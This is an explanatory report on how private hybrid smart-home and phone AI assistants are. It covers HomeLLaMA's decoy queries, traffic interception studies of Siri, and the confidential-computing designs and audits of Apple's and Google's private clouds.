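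HomeLLaMA used less than 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, which Huang and colleagues consider affordable for a typical household. That seems optimistic, since many families own no computer with that much graphics memory. A 4-bit version would run on a much cheaper card, but the researchers published device scores only for 16 and 8 bits. Of the other models they tried inside HomeLLaMA, Qwen2-1.5B and Phi3-3B needed less memory but performed poorly, while LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-70B did better but needed at least 24 gigabytes.

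In an online survey, 100 volunteers rated HomeLLaMA, SAGE (a GPT-4 assistant) and the local assistant built on Gemma. They were nearly as satisfied with HomeLLaMA's plans as with SAGE's, and gave HomeLLaMA the highest score for adapting to a user, about 4.35 out of 5. On privacy, they rated it above SAGE and slightly below the fully local assistant. The volunteers judged recorded answers to commands and corrections that the researchers had chosen, so the survey can't show how well HomeLLaMA would handle their own requests. The privacy ratings measure how safe people felt, which depends heavily on what the researchers told them about each assistant.

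Ten of the volunteers then used HomeLLaMA itself on a laboratory computer. Over 25 days they each had 50 short exchanges with it, about 46 minutes of use in all. After each exchange, HomeLLaMA saved a brief record of the user's preferences and the plan they had accepted, and it retrieved the three most relevant records for each new command. Ratings for ease of use rose above 4.2 out of 5. More importantly for privacy, the users called on the cloud less over time and hardly used it by the fiftieth exchange.

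This is encouraging because it suggests that an assistant can become more private as it learns its users' preferences. But the study had no comparison group without saved preferences, and the volunteers may have learned which commands worked, repeated themselves, or stopped asking for better plans. Giving two commands a day in a laboratory is also very different from everyday use by a family at home.

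### Hiding a command among decoys

When a HomeLLaMA user does approve cloud help, a component called PrivShield tries to hide what the user asked. Take the command "Anna's asleep, so make the flat dark and quiet":

1. The local model removes personal details and rewrites the command in neutral language, perhaps as "Make the home dark and quiet."
2. It writes a number of decoys, N, which are believable home commands on unrelated subjects. With N set to 4, they might concern the coffee machine, the garage door, the bathroom fan and the garden sprinkler.
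3. PrivShield numbers the five commands, shuffles them and records which one is real. That record stays in the house.
4. It sends all five to the cloud model in a single query, and the cloud model writes a plan for each.
5. PrivShield keeps the plan for the real command and discards the other four. The local model then adapts it to the home's devices and the user's preferences, neither of which the cloud model has received.

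The user can choose N before setting up HomeLLaMA. More decoys hide the real request better, but they also cost more and take longer, because with 19 decoys the cloud model has to write 20 plans, only one of which is used.

To test PrivShield, Huang and colleagues assumed a provider that answers queries properly but also studies them to learn what people do at home. They used GPT-4 as the attacker and gave it a series of queries, each mixing a real command with 2, 4, 9 or 19 decoys. They told it that human commands might look different from machine-written ones and asked it to pick out the real command in each query.

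If commands arrived without decoys, a provider would succeed 100% of the time. With decoys, GPT-4 succeeded far less often, and its success rate fell further when there were more decoys or when better local models wrote them. It did not improve as it saw more queries.

However, an attacker's success rate should be compared with random guessing, not with 100%. PrivShield works well only to the extent that attackers stay close to the rate they would get by guessing. With N decoys, a random guess is right on average once in every N + 1 attempts, which is 33% of the time with 2 decoys, 20% with 4, 10% with 9 and 5% with 19. A success rate of 30% would be slightly worse than guessing with 2 decoys but six times the rate from guessing with 19.

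A single GPT-4 with one set of instructions is also a fairly weak attacker. A provider could download the same small model, use it to produce thousands of decoys, and train a program specifically to recognise them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such programs might do better and suggest adding more decoys in response. That would help against guessing, but less against a program that can reliably spot machine-made commands. (The rewriting step gives some protection here, because the real command is partly machine-made too.)

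Habits are probably a bigger problem. The test commands came from a general collection, so GPT-4 had no single household's routine to discover, but real people repeat themselves. If an account sends a mixed query every few evenings, and one command always concerns a baby's room while the others jump between sprinklers and coffee machines, the provider can work out which command is real without examining the wording. The finding that more queries didn't help GPT-4 is therefore little evidence of what a provider could learn from a year of one family's queries.

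PrivShield is also designed only for home commands. In the previous section's example, one partner asked whether heartburn was normal at twelve weeks. Rewriting could remove a name from that question but would have to keep its meaning, and the question would be easy to spot among 19 commands about lights and fans. Hiding it would require decoys about other people's health problems.

Huang and colleagues point out that the total exposure also depends on how often the assistant uses the cloud:

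share of all commands identified = share sent to the cloud × attacker's success rate

If 10% of commands go to the cloud and the provider identifies 30% of those, it learns 3% of the household's commands. Halving the number of commands the local model fails on would reduce this share as much as halving the provider's success rate, and a better local model would also save the user time and money. Decoys seem most useful as a backup for the few requests that a local model can't handle.

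### Tests with Home Assistant

In *On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant*, Birkmose, Reece and colleagues (2025) tried to run language models on only the main processor of a modest computer, without a graphics card. They fine-tuned the models on artificial examples so that a single model could both produce the instruction for a device and reply to the user.

The versions with 16 and 8 bits per parameter remained accurate. At 4 bits the model still wrote fluent replies but was noticeably worse at choosing the right device and action, probably because many different sentences can make an acceptable reply, while an instruction has to name exactly the right device. In a home, the assistant may then confirm that it has turned off the heater when it has turned off the fan.

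An 8-billion-parameter model quantised to 4 bits fits into 4 or 5 gigabytes, but it may not work as well as the full version. A 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes up about the same space and might make fewer mistakes when controlling devices, though this will vary between models and quantisation methods.

Accuracy was around 80% to 86% on messier commands written by people and on kinds of request outside the training examples. Ordinary requests to turn on a light should go wrong less often. Each query took five to six seconds, which Birkmose and colleagues consider acceptable for single commands but too slow for a conversation.

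Two students in Switzerland, Hintermann and Homberger (2025), made a broader comparison in *SmartEdge Assistant*. They connected models to Home Assistant and ran about 400 tasks, from single commands to multi-step problems. Each task started the devices in a known state and defined the correct outcome, which is a stricter test than checking a list of device names. They tested 14 downloadable models with 0.5 to 34 billion parameters and three others for comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.

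Larger models generally did better, and GPT-5 did best. The good local models needed high-end consumer hardware and answered slowly, although the students had aimed for a response within two to three seconds. The students were surprised that the models did not do much better in a small flat than in a house with many more rooms and devices. If this holds more widely, a large home isn't in itself a reason to use the cloud.

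GPT-5 also failed some tasks. The students concluded that the language model wasn't always the cause, and that giving it better tools and more information about the home would help. If the smart-home system has no record of which lamp stands next to the sofa, neither a local model nor a cloud model can identify it, so sending the request to the cloud exposes the user's words without improving the result. A household with a disappointing local assistant might do better to give its devices clearer names before paying for a larger model.

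All these tests probably underestimate what a household can run in late 2026. LLaMA3-8B was released in April 2024, and Code Llama, one of the three model families in the Swiss project, in 2023. Small models have improved a lot since then, so someone who installs Qwen3 8B or a newer model on the same computer should expect fewer failures. However, better training doesn't reduce the memory a model needs. Eight billion parameters stored at 4 bits each still take up about 4 gigabytes.

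### Requests that need outside information

Even a perfect local model needs outside data to answer some requests, such as questions about tomorrow's weather, a delayed train or the price of paper towels. It can still limit what data leaves the house. If someone asks, "Will it rain on Mum's funeral on Thursday?", the assistant only needs to request Thursday's forecast for the town. The weather service doesn't learn about the funeral, and no company receives a recording of the person's voice.

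This works less well for open questions. A small model can answer the question about heartburn from its training, but it is more likely than a large one to get medical facts wrong. If it searches the web instead, the search company may receive "heartburn twelve weeks pregnant", which reveals about as much as asking a cloud assistant would have.

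## What leaves the home when a hybrid assistant calls the cloud, and who can tell?

Hybrid assistants differ in how they decide where to process each request. Home Assistant follows a fixed rule, while HomeLLaMA asks the user. An assistant could also use its local model to assess its own answers and send requests with doubtful answers to the cloud, but small models do this unreliably because they can report success after controlling the wrong device.

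According to Apple's Siri privacy policy of 26 October 2026, Siri AI can use Private Cloud Compute, which runs on Apple's servers, to analyse a request and find the best way to respond, including whether the device could handle it. A request may therefore leave the home even if the device could have handled it. Apple also writes that the device may process a request itself, but it doesn't state what share of requests stay on the device or what rule determines which ones do.

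On its support pages, Apple still says the servers are for complex requests. That description and the one in the October policy could both be accurate, because Apple Intelligence also covers features such as notification summaries, which Apple says its on-device models write. The October policy is more specific about spoken requests.

If a user leaves Siri AI off, the device processes requests itself "whenever possible" and sends the rest to Apple's ordinary Siri servers, never to Private Cloud Compute. Turning Siri AI on may therefore send more requests out of the home, but to servers with stronger protections.

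### What goes with the request

Suppose someone says, "Remind Sam about his insulin when he gets home." To set the reminder, the assistant has to identify which Sam is meant, where his home is, and which app keeps the reminders.

Siri AI gathers this information with software that Apple calls the system orchestrator. It coordinates data from an index of the phone's contents, whatever is on the screen, and tools that carry out actions inside apps, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. Apple says the index and the tools work entirely on the device, which keeps the search itself private. But if a server model writes the answer, the phone has to send it any relevant search results. These might be a name and an address for Sam's reminder, or a letter from the hospital for "What did the consultant say about Sam?"

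Apple says that only relevant data goes to Private Cloud Compute. Its Siri policy also lists details that a device may send to Apple to help Siri understand people, beyond the names of homes and accessories:

- the names and nicknames of contacts, and relationships such as "my dad"
- the names of installed apps
- labels, such as the names of alarms, reminder lists and people in photos
- the music and podcasts the user enjoys
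- the device's location at the time of the request, if the user has allowed Siri to use it.

A reminder list called "Divorce lawyer" reveals a lot before anyone has asked the assistant anything about it.

Apple counts a request to play an album as a search, and it stores searches to improve its products unless the user turns off a setting called Help Apple Improve Search. Apple also says that a HomePod may need extra server processing of audio and transcripts. A household that mostly uses its speaker for music could therefore leave a fairly full record of its requests with Apple, even if the language model never handles them.

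### Does the assistant ask first?

Apple asks people whether to turn on Siri AI, but its policy doesn't mention asking again before each request goes to a server. It can also be hard to notice that a request has begun. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), points out that Siri now shares an interface with the iPhone's search feature, so someone who pulls down on the screen to find an app or a contact also invokes Siri.

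Apple does ask for permission in some narrower cases. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features* reports that, during testing, Apple's 2026 software showed a permission prompt before some features, such as a shape generator in its office apps, sent data to Google's cloud. During setup, Apple also asks users whether they will help improve its models, and they can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now" (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). Apple says that if users agree, a reviewer may see related details such as contact names and installed apps alongside the request.

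A single switch that kept everything on the device would be more useful than a prompt before every request, which most people would soon tire of and approve without reading. EFF has called for such a switch and notes that Samsung already offers one. When a developer asked about the 2026 software, an Apple product manager replied that the company provides no way to limit Apple Intelligence to on-device features, though organisations can turn off individual features that may use a server.

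### AppleStorm

A privacy policy lists what a device may send. In *AppleStorm*, Magid (2025) intercepted Siri's traffic to find out what it actually sent. Magid, who works for the Israeli security company Lumia Security, tested a Mac running macOS Sequoia with Apple Intelligence turned on.

Magid intercepted the traffic with a proxy, a program that sits between a computer and the internet. The proxy presents its own security certificate, decrypts what the computer sends, records it, and encrypts it again for the real server. This didn't work at first for part of Siri's traffic, because Siri accepted only particular Apple certificates, a precaution called certificate pinning. Magid bypassed the check by altering Siri's program while it ran on the Mac. The decrypted data had no description of its format, so Magid had to work out what some of it meant.

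"Hello" and "What is the time right now?" produced no traffic. "What is the weather today?" produced two transmissions, one to Apple's dictation server and one to its search server. Together with later tests, they showed Siri sending:

- coordinates that pointed to the café where Magid was working
- a list of installed weather apps, including one inside a copy of Windows running on the Mac
- the names of apps that were open at the time
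- details of audio playback, among which Magid found the title of a confidential document from the note-taking app Notion.

A question about email produced a similar list of email programs. Magid concluded that Siri looked for apps related to the subject of each request and reported them to Apple.

The most serious finding was that when Magid used Siri to send a WhatsApp message, Siri also sent the text and the recipient's phone number to Apple's ordinary Siri servers, outside Private Cloud Compute. Siri still sent both after Magid withdrew its permission to learn from WhatsApp.

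Magid then blocked Siri from reaching Apple's servers and sent another message, which still went through. The Mac had evidently determined the app, the recipient and the text by itself. A server might still help with a mumbled message or an unusual name, but Magid's test shows that Siri sent the text to Apple even when it didn't need that help.

Magid's *AppleStorm* slides classify requests involving messages, email and calendars as on-device tasks. All three types of request still sent Apple the list of open apps and details of audio playback, and message requests also sent the contents of the messages. A maker could truthfully call such a task "on-device" because the device does the work, even though a copy of the request leaves the house.

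Lumia Security sells tools for monitoring this kind of traffic, so it had a commercial interest in finding a problem. Interception can't show what Apple did with the data after it arrived. But the blocking test is simple enough for other researchers to repeat, and it doesn't depend on how Magid decoded the data.

### How Apple responded

Magid reported the findings to Apple in February 2025. In March, by Magid's account, Apple acknowledged the issue and said it would work towards a fix. In July, Apple said instead that the problem didn't concern Apple Intelligence and came from how outside services such as WhatsApp used SiriKit, Apple's system for connecting other companies' apps to Siri.

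Magid tested that explanation with two other apps. Messages sent through iMessage, Apple's own service, showed the same behaviour, as did messages sent through a small app that Magid built by following Apple's SiriKit documentation. If the behaviour came from WhatsApp misusing SiriKit, an app that followed Apple's instructions should have behaved differently.

Apple told CyberScoop that it "respectfully disagrees" with the research, and argued that its policies already disclosed these practices (*Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence’s data handling*, 2025). Apple is right about some of the data, since its Siri policy covers location and the names of installed apps. But disclosure doesn't explain why Siri sent the text of a message that the Mac could deliver without help. Users also couldn't easily tell which policy applied. Magid found that a question about the weather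 went to Siri's servers, while the same question addressed to ChatGPT through Siri went to Apple Intelligence's servers under a different policy. Siri also sent a second copy of ChatGPT requests to its own servers.

### Does this apply to Siri AI?

The measurements cover the older Siri, running 2024 software. Apple has since rebuilt the assistant, and nobody seems to have published a similar interception study of Siri AI.

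Under Apple's October 2026 policy, the finding about messages may no longer hold. Apple says that when Siri AI is on, a request stays on the device or goes to Private Cloud Compute. If that also covers dictated messages, their text no longer goes to the servers Magid identified. The other findings are more likely to be current, because the policy still allows devices to send app names, contact names and location to Apple, and searches still go to servers that store them. Anyone who leaves Siri AI off, or whose device can't run it, may still be using a system close to the one Magid tested.

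### How 5% becomes 550 requests

Take a household that makes 30 requests a day, with an assistant that sends only 5% of them to the cloud:

30 requests × 365 days × 0.05 ≈ 550 requests a year

This is a third of what leaves the house at the 15% failure rate used earlier, but the assistant would still contact the cloud on most days. If each of the day's 30 requests independently has a 5% chance of going to the cloud, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. In practice, difficult requests probably cluster, such as on an evening when someone falls ill.

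The percentage also treats all requests as equally private. Suppose that 300 of the household's 10,950 requests in a year concern something sensitive, such as an illness, a debt or an argument, and that the local model fails at half of these because they are long and unusual. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Requests a year | Sent to the cloud | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 300 | 150 | 50% |
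| Other | 10,650 | 400 | about 4% |
| All | 10,950 | 550 | about 5% |

A maker could advertise that 95% of requests never leave the home, and half of the sensitive ones would still go to its servers.

When a hybrid assistant sends a follow-up question to the cloud, it may also send several earlier turns of the conversation, including some that the local model had already answered at home. If someone asks the local model about a new prescription and then adds, "Is it safe with the other one?", a cloud model can't answer without the earlier exchange. The assistant counts this as one fallback, however many turns it sends.

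If an assistant sends requests to a server to decide where to process them, as Siri AI sometimes does, a maker that counts only the requests answered in the cloud will understate how many leave the home. In the extreme case, all 10,950 requests would go to the server, and 10,400 would come back for the device to handle. A useful figure for buyers would count every request whose words or recording left the home, wherever it was then processed.

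### Checking a claim of local processing

A household can test a maker's claim in four main ways, and none of them is enough alone.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the internet | Which requests the equipment at home can handle | Copies that a device sends when online, or saves for later |
| Log destinations | Which servers a device contacts, when, and how much it sends | The contents, and anything that travels through a phone |
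| Decrypt the traffic | The data itself | Traffic from devices that reject the tester's certificate, and anything sent after the test |
| Block by default | Whether a device works without its maker's servers | Data that passes through a permitted server or another device |

Disconnecting the internet is the easiest test to run, but also the easiest to misread. Magid's WhatsApp message couldn't have reached its recipient without a connection, but Siri's part of the work would have passed the test because it didn't depend on Apple's servers. Echo speakers with Local Voice Control would pass too, even though they send Amazon the recordings later. The test shows only that a device can work offline. To learn whether it also works without the cloud when it is online, the household has to reconnect it and keep monitoring it.

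Many home routers can log the connections each device makes. According to Magid, Apple uses different servers for dictation, search and Private Cloud Compute, so a log can indicate which system received a request even though the contents are encrypted. But devices reach Private Cloud Compute through relays at the networking companies Cloudflare and Fastly, so a log that records only who owns each address would show those companies instead of Apple.

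The amount of data a device sends is another clue. Compressed speech takes up roughly 3 kilobytes a second, so a five-second recording comes to about 15 kilobytes, and a burst of that size after every request would be suspicious. Transcripts are much harder to spot. A day's transcripts, at 30 requests of 60 characters each, take up less than 2 kilobytes, and a year's would be smaller than many photographs. A device could include each day's transcripts in a routine overnight status report.

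Academic researchers have developed more careful methods, mostly to show what an eavesdropper could learn. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) reviews the field. Fingerprinting means recognising devices, or what they are doing, from patterns in their traffic. PingPong, a 2019 fingerprinting project, looks for short sequences of packets that accompany particular events, such as a bulb turning on.

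A household can use the same idea to test its own speaker. Someone makes 20 simple requests at recorded times, leaves 20 periods of silence, and checks whether the speaker sends more data after the requests than during the silences. If it does, even after a request like "Turn off the kitchen light", some information about that request is probably leaving the house. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, since the speaker may store the data and send it later.

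Protection against eavesdroppers can also make this check harder. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025) proposes a way to camouflage smart-home traffic so that outsiders can't interpret it. If a maker adopted something similar, an internet provider would learn less about the household, but a householder would also find it harder to tell what the speaker sends.

Decrypting the traffic shows most directly what leaves the home, but Magid could alter Siri's program only because a Mac lets its owner run other software. Most speakers and hubs don't. Weak security sometimes lets researchers read the traffic anyway. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) examined where home devices sent their data, how much of it they encrypted, and whether they checked security certificates correctly. When a device fails to check, a researcher can read its traffic with an ordinary proxy.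 An attacker on the same network can do the same, so the devices whose privacy is easiest to verify may be the least secure.

Blocking by default serves as a test and also prevents data from leaving the home. The owner sets the router to refuse every outside connection from a device, then permits only those it needs. Magid advises organisations to block Apple's dictation server and says this shouldn't hinder Siri, but that blocking the search server would make Siri less capable. For a home server that controls local lamps and locks, the owner can often block all outside connections.

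The method has two main weaknesses. A blocked device can't download security fixes, and if the owner lifts the block once a month to install them, any data the device has saved could leave then. A device may also send data through another device. A HomePod mini 2 relies on a nearby iPhone for Siri AI, so a rule that covers only the speaker wouldn't stop requests the phone passes on.

### What users know, and what logs and labels add

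Few people will run any of these tests, so most depend on what makers tell them. Studies from before the current assistants found that many users had only a rough idea of what happened to their requests. For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (2019), Malkin, Deatrick, Tong and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Almost half didn't know that the companies stored their recordings permanently and let them review those recordings. For *More than Smart Speakers* (2019), Abdi, Ramokapane and Such interviewed 17 users, who held differing beliefs about where their data was stored and processed. These users often thought only of their own household and the assistant's maker, even if they used other companies' services through the speaker.

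Hybrid assistants have probably made it harder to understand what leaves the home, because one person can make two similar requests and have them processed in different places. Even specialists at EFF who went through Apple's and Google's documentation couldn't find clear answers to some of their questions about how the companies' assistants handled private messages.

Apple offers a request log, the Apple Intelligence & PCC Report, which users can turn on in the privacy settings and export as a file. It lists requests sent to Private Cloud Compute, including those from an Apple Watch, and requests to outside services such as ChatGPT. Apple warns that recent requests may be missing if face or fingerprint recognition is temporarily off. More importantly, Apple's description of the log doesn't include requests to its ordinary Siri and search servers. The WhatsApp text that Magid intercepted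 went to one of those servers, so it probably wouldn't have appeared in the log. Apple explains how to turn on the log for iPhones, iPads, Macs and its headset, but gives no instructions for a HomePod or HomeView.

Apple says that a device's settings indicate whether it processes speech itself for dictation and the older Siri. This is helpful for a dictated note, but it applies only to speech recognition, and the text may still go to a search server. Google's activity history covers more of what people ask Gemini, but EFF found entries as vague as "Prompted a Communications query", and a user can't tell from these what Google received.

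Privacy labels in Apple's App Store, which developers fill in themselves, don't show everything that leaves the home. Under Apple's rules, a developer "collects" data only if someone can access it for longer than it takes to answer the request. An assistant app could therefore send every request to a server, delete each one after answering, and correctly carry the label "Data Not Collected".

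## Can a cloud be made as private as a device?

Encryption can protect a request on its way to a server, but the request must be decrypted before the model there can process it. If someone asks Siri AI, "What did the consultant say about Sam?", a server that writes the answer needs the question and the hospital letter in plain text. In an ordinary cloud, the household then has to trust what the company says about how it handles them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how such data could be exposed unintentionally. A new version of the software might log more than the old one did, or an engineer rescuing data from a failing server might copy people's requests along with it. Outsiders normally couldn't detect either.

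Confidential computing tries to protect data with hardware instead of relying on the company's promise. The processor encrypts and isolates part of the memory, called an enclave, so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read it. The hardware can also sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which software is running in the enclave. Apple's own servers apply the same idea to the whole machine.

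### One request to Private Cloud Compute

Suppose the phone has decided to send the question about Sam to a server.

1. The phone asks which servers are free. A program that spreads work across the data centre replies with a small group of them. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a particular person towards a particular server.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate, which Apple issues after inspecting the hardware, and its attestation. The attestation contains short fingerprints calculated from the server's software, and changing a single character of a program would change its fingerprint. The phone compares these with a transparency log, a public list that Apple can add to but can't delete from unnoticed. It sends nothing to a server whose fingerprints aren't there.
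3. The phone encrypts the question and the letter so that only the approved servers in the group can decrypt them.
4. The encrypted request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address. The relay can see the address but not the request. The server can read the request but never receives the address.
5. One server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
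6. The server deletes the data. Whenever it restarts, it also discards the key to its own storage, so nobody can read anything left there by mistake.

Even with the sender hidden, Apple has to turn away people who aren't entitled to use the service. The phone therefore attaches a single-use pass that Apple has signed without seeing it. The method is called an RSA blind signature, and an example with small numbers shows how it works. Suppose Apple publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Every result below is the remainder after dividing by 33.

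- The phone picks 5 as its pass and 2 as a random disguise. It sends Apple 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
- Apple confirms that the phone is entitled to a pass and signs the disguised number by calculating 7⁷, which leaves 28.
- The phone removes the disguise by dividing 28 by 2, and gets 14.
- Later, the phone presents 5 and 14. Anyone can check that 14³ leaves 5, which shows that Apple signed the pass.

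Apple has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't tell which phone the pass came from. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Encrypting each request to a small group of servers also limits the damage from a break-in. Suppose an attacker controls one server in 10,000 and each phone encrypts its request to 20 servers (both numbers are invented). The attacker could decrypt at most 0.2% of requests. A household that sends 550 requests a year to the cloud would have about one exposed, and the attacker couldn't choose which household's requests to decrypt.

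### Apple's five requirements

Apple designed the system around five requirements, which in plain words are:

- Stateless computation: the servers use the data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards, even in logs.
- Enforceable guarantees: the technology itself has to prevent misuse, without depending on staff to follow rules.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's engineers have no special way into a running server, even in an emergency.
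- Non-targetability: nobody can go after one person's data without attacking the system broadly, which Apple would probably notice.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers really run it.

A system that met these requirements would have prevented the broad employee access in the Alexa children's case. It would also give customers a better way to check that a company deletes their data, though in practice they would have to rely on researchers to inspect the system.

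### What a matching fingerprint proves

Apple promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. So for some weeks, a phone may trust a program that nobody outside Apple has examined. The log still discourages cheating during that time, because Apple couldn't remove the evidence later.

A matching fingerprint also doesn't mean the software is safe. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw that a researcher called Drinor found in the program that sets up each server at startup. An attacker who could supply the setup instructions could write files with full control of the machine. Drinor used this to redirect the server's usage reports to an outside computer. One function that should have checked the instructions was empty in Apple's published source code.

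Drinor found the flaw using Apple's public research environment, which runs the real server software on a researcher's own computer, and received $150,000. This is good evidence that publishing the software helps, since outsiders could hardly have found the flaw in a closed system. But phones would have accepted the flawed version, because its fingerprint was correctly listed in the log.

According to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's statement that it had effective controls over how it sets up Private Cloud Compute. The examination covered the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Apple announced a large change to the hardware.

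### The move to Google's data centres

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Apple then extended it to Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and requests in which the model uses several tools. The models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the five requirements remain the same, but a household now has to trust more companies.

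| | Apple's own servers | Servers on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that process requests | Apple's | Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips |
| Hardware behind the attestation | Apple's Secure Enclave | Security features from several makers, including Google's Titan chip |
| Company with physical access | Apple | Google |
| Company that approves the software | Apple | Apple |

To make up for this, Apple keeps its own permanent record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. It also requires the attestation for any component that could leak users' data to rely on hardware from at least two independent companies, so an attacker who broke one company's security chip would still have to break another's. InfoQ (2026) interprets these measures as a sign that Apple has little trust in the infrastructure it rents.

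Ordinary confidential computing treats the software outside the enclave as untrusted and leaves it out of the checks. Apple includes it, because a program running beside an enclave can sometimes infer something about what happens inside. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple built an open-source version of this outside software so that others can inspect it.

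In June, Apple wrote that the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. It also promised an updated security guide and details of a research programme later in the year. The preview is over and Siri AI is in everyday use, but as of early December 2026 Apple doesn't appear to have announced that the full set is in place. Going by Apple's timetable, it probably is, but until Apple confirms it, a household can't assume that a request on Google's servers gets all the protection it would get on Apple's.

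### Attacks on protected hardware

Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves designed by major chip makers. Some attacks measure side effects of a calculation, such as its timing or power use. Others require physical access to the machine so that the attacker can attach equipment to its memory. Chip makers can fix many of the flaws with updates, but they have often treated physical attacks as something enclaves aren't meant to stop.

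Physical attacks matter more in a rented data centre, because the landlord controls the building. Apple takes detailed images of its own servers' components before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the machine arrives. These measures are meant to make a large attack expensive and easy to notice. An attack on a single machine is still possible, but the relay and the small groups of servers stop the attacker from using it to target a chosen person.

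An attacker who breaks into an enclave once may also be able to exploit the breach for a long time. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes such a weakness in a similar system at Meta. The server's attestation contained no timestamp and no random number from the user's device, so someone who had stolen one valid attestation and its keys could have kept reusing them. The usual remedy is for the device to send a fresh random number and accept only an attestation that includes it.

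The same audit found that Meta's server could have given each user a different key for the relay. The key would then have identified the user, defeating the purpose of hiding their address. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum analysis of these systems, notes that Apple prevents this by publishing its relay keys in the transparency log. Both of Meta's mistakes were in the software around the enclave, so perfect hardware would not have prevented them.

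### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Yagnik (2025) promised in *Private AI Compute* that nobody except the user could access the data, "not even Google".

A request to Google follows much the same route as one to Apple. The phone gets an anonymous pass, connects through a relay at Cloudflare or Fastly, and sends the encrypted request to a server in an AMD enclave. Other enclaves choose a machine to run the model and check the answer against Google's policies. The model runs on Google's own AI chips. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says nobody can log in to the machines that hold these chips. The system discards the data when the session ends.

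The important difference at launch was that a phone using Google's system relied on Google to check the servers, whereas an iPhone itself compares a server's attestation with the public log. The phone using Google's system had a built-in public key and would communicate only with a server that could use the matching private key. One Google system held that private key, and another, called Borg Prime, examined the server's attestation before authorising the server to use the key.

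Google published fingerprints of the programs on its servers but not the programs themselves, so an outsider could see that a program had changed without knowing what the new version did. *OpenPcc* (2026), a June paper on building an open system of this kind, calls Google's assurances hard to verify for this reason.

Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google published a tamper-proof public record of its server software in September, an updated technical description, and the results of an independent audit. Devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. How much this improves privacy depends on whether outsiders can examine the software as well as the record.

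Private AI Compute originally kept no user data after a task ended, which is a problem for an assistant that should remember, for example, that a user takes insulin. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a plan to add memory. Google would store each user's data in encrypted form, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. An enclave would briefly decrypt the data to handle a request, then encrypt it again. Google has described possible uses on glasses, laptops and phones, but these are not products yet.

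The memory would remove the original system's simplest protection, which was that no data remained to steal. If the encryption works as planned, a thief at Google would get only unreadable records, but could keep them and might later get the key from a stolen phone.

### What NCC Group found

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system before launch. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on the project. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that 15 of those days went to the public summary.

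The review left out the AMD hardware platform that the enclaves depend on and the phone apps that send the requests, so it can't show that the enclaves withstand attack or that an app sends only what it should. The consultants also had to rely on Google in several places. They had no access of their own, so they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed three programs to check that a crash wouldn't save a copy of users' data. They looked briefly at more than 370 internal services that the servers could contact, with limited information about what each did.

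They reported eleven problems, none rated high or critical. Two of the three medium-rated ones could let an attacker overload parts of the system. The third was a timing weakness that might reveal who had sent a request.

Google separates a user's identity from the request with two servers. One checks the phone and issues an anonymous pass, and the other receives the request without any information identifying the phone. But both can record the time. If the first server issued a pass to only one phone at 3:12 in the morning and a question about pregnancy reached the second a moment later, someone who could see both records could link the question to the phone. Unusual behaviour, such as regularly uploading large documents or always sending requests in pairs, makes this easier.

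Repeated requests could also help an attacker identify the sender. If a service has a million devices and a random 1% are active in any given minute, one request narrows the possible senders to about 10,000, a second to about 100, and a third to the real sender and about one other. This works only if the attacker knows that all three requests came from the same home. Google's system is designed to hide that, but the wording of the requests might reveal it, for example if they all mention a child's unusual name.

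Anderson and colleagues thought the timing attack would be hard to carry out, but still considered it the most prominent privacy risk in the system because a lone insider could in principle attempt it and Google probably wouldn't notice. Google called the risk theoretical and said that matching requests to users is difficult because so many people use the system at once. That answer is reasonable when the service is busy, but weaker during quiet hours or for people with unusual habits. The consultants understood that Google was also working on a fix.

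The system also had a smaller leak. It didn't pad messages to hide their length, so an eavesdropper could work out how long a request and its answer were. *Whisper Leak* used similar clues to guess the topics of conversations.

The relay protects users even if Google acts against them, but not if Google and the relay company work together, because the relay company knows the user's address and Google can access the request. Anderson and colleagues thought a court order was the most likely reason the two would work together, and they expected Google's plans for outside verification to make even that detectable.

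The consultants' overall conclusion was favourable, with one large exception. Users have strong protection against a dishonest employee, but Google "as a whole organization" could still decide to expose their data. It could have Borg Prime approve an altered server that secretly copied every request. The consultants considered this power unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data, and they knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had omitted.

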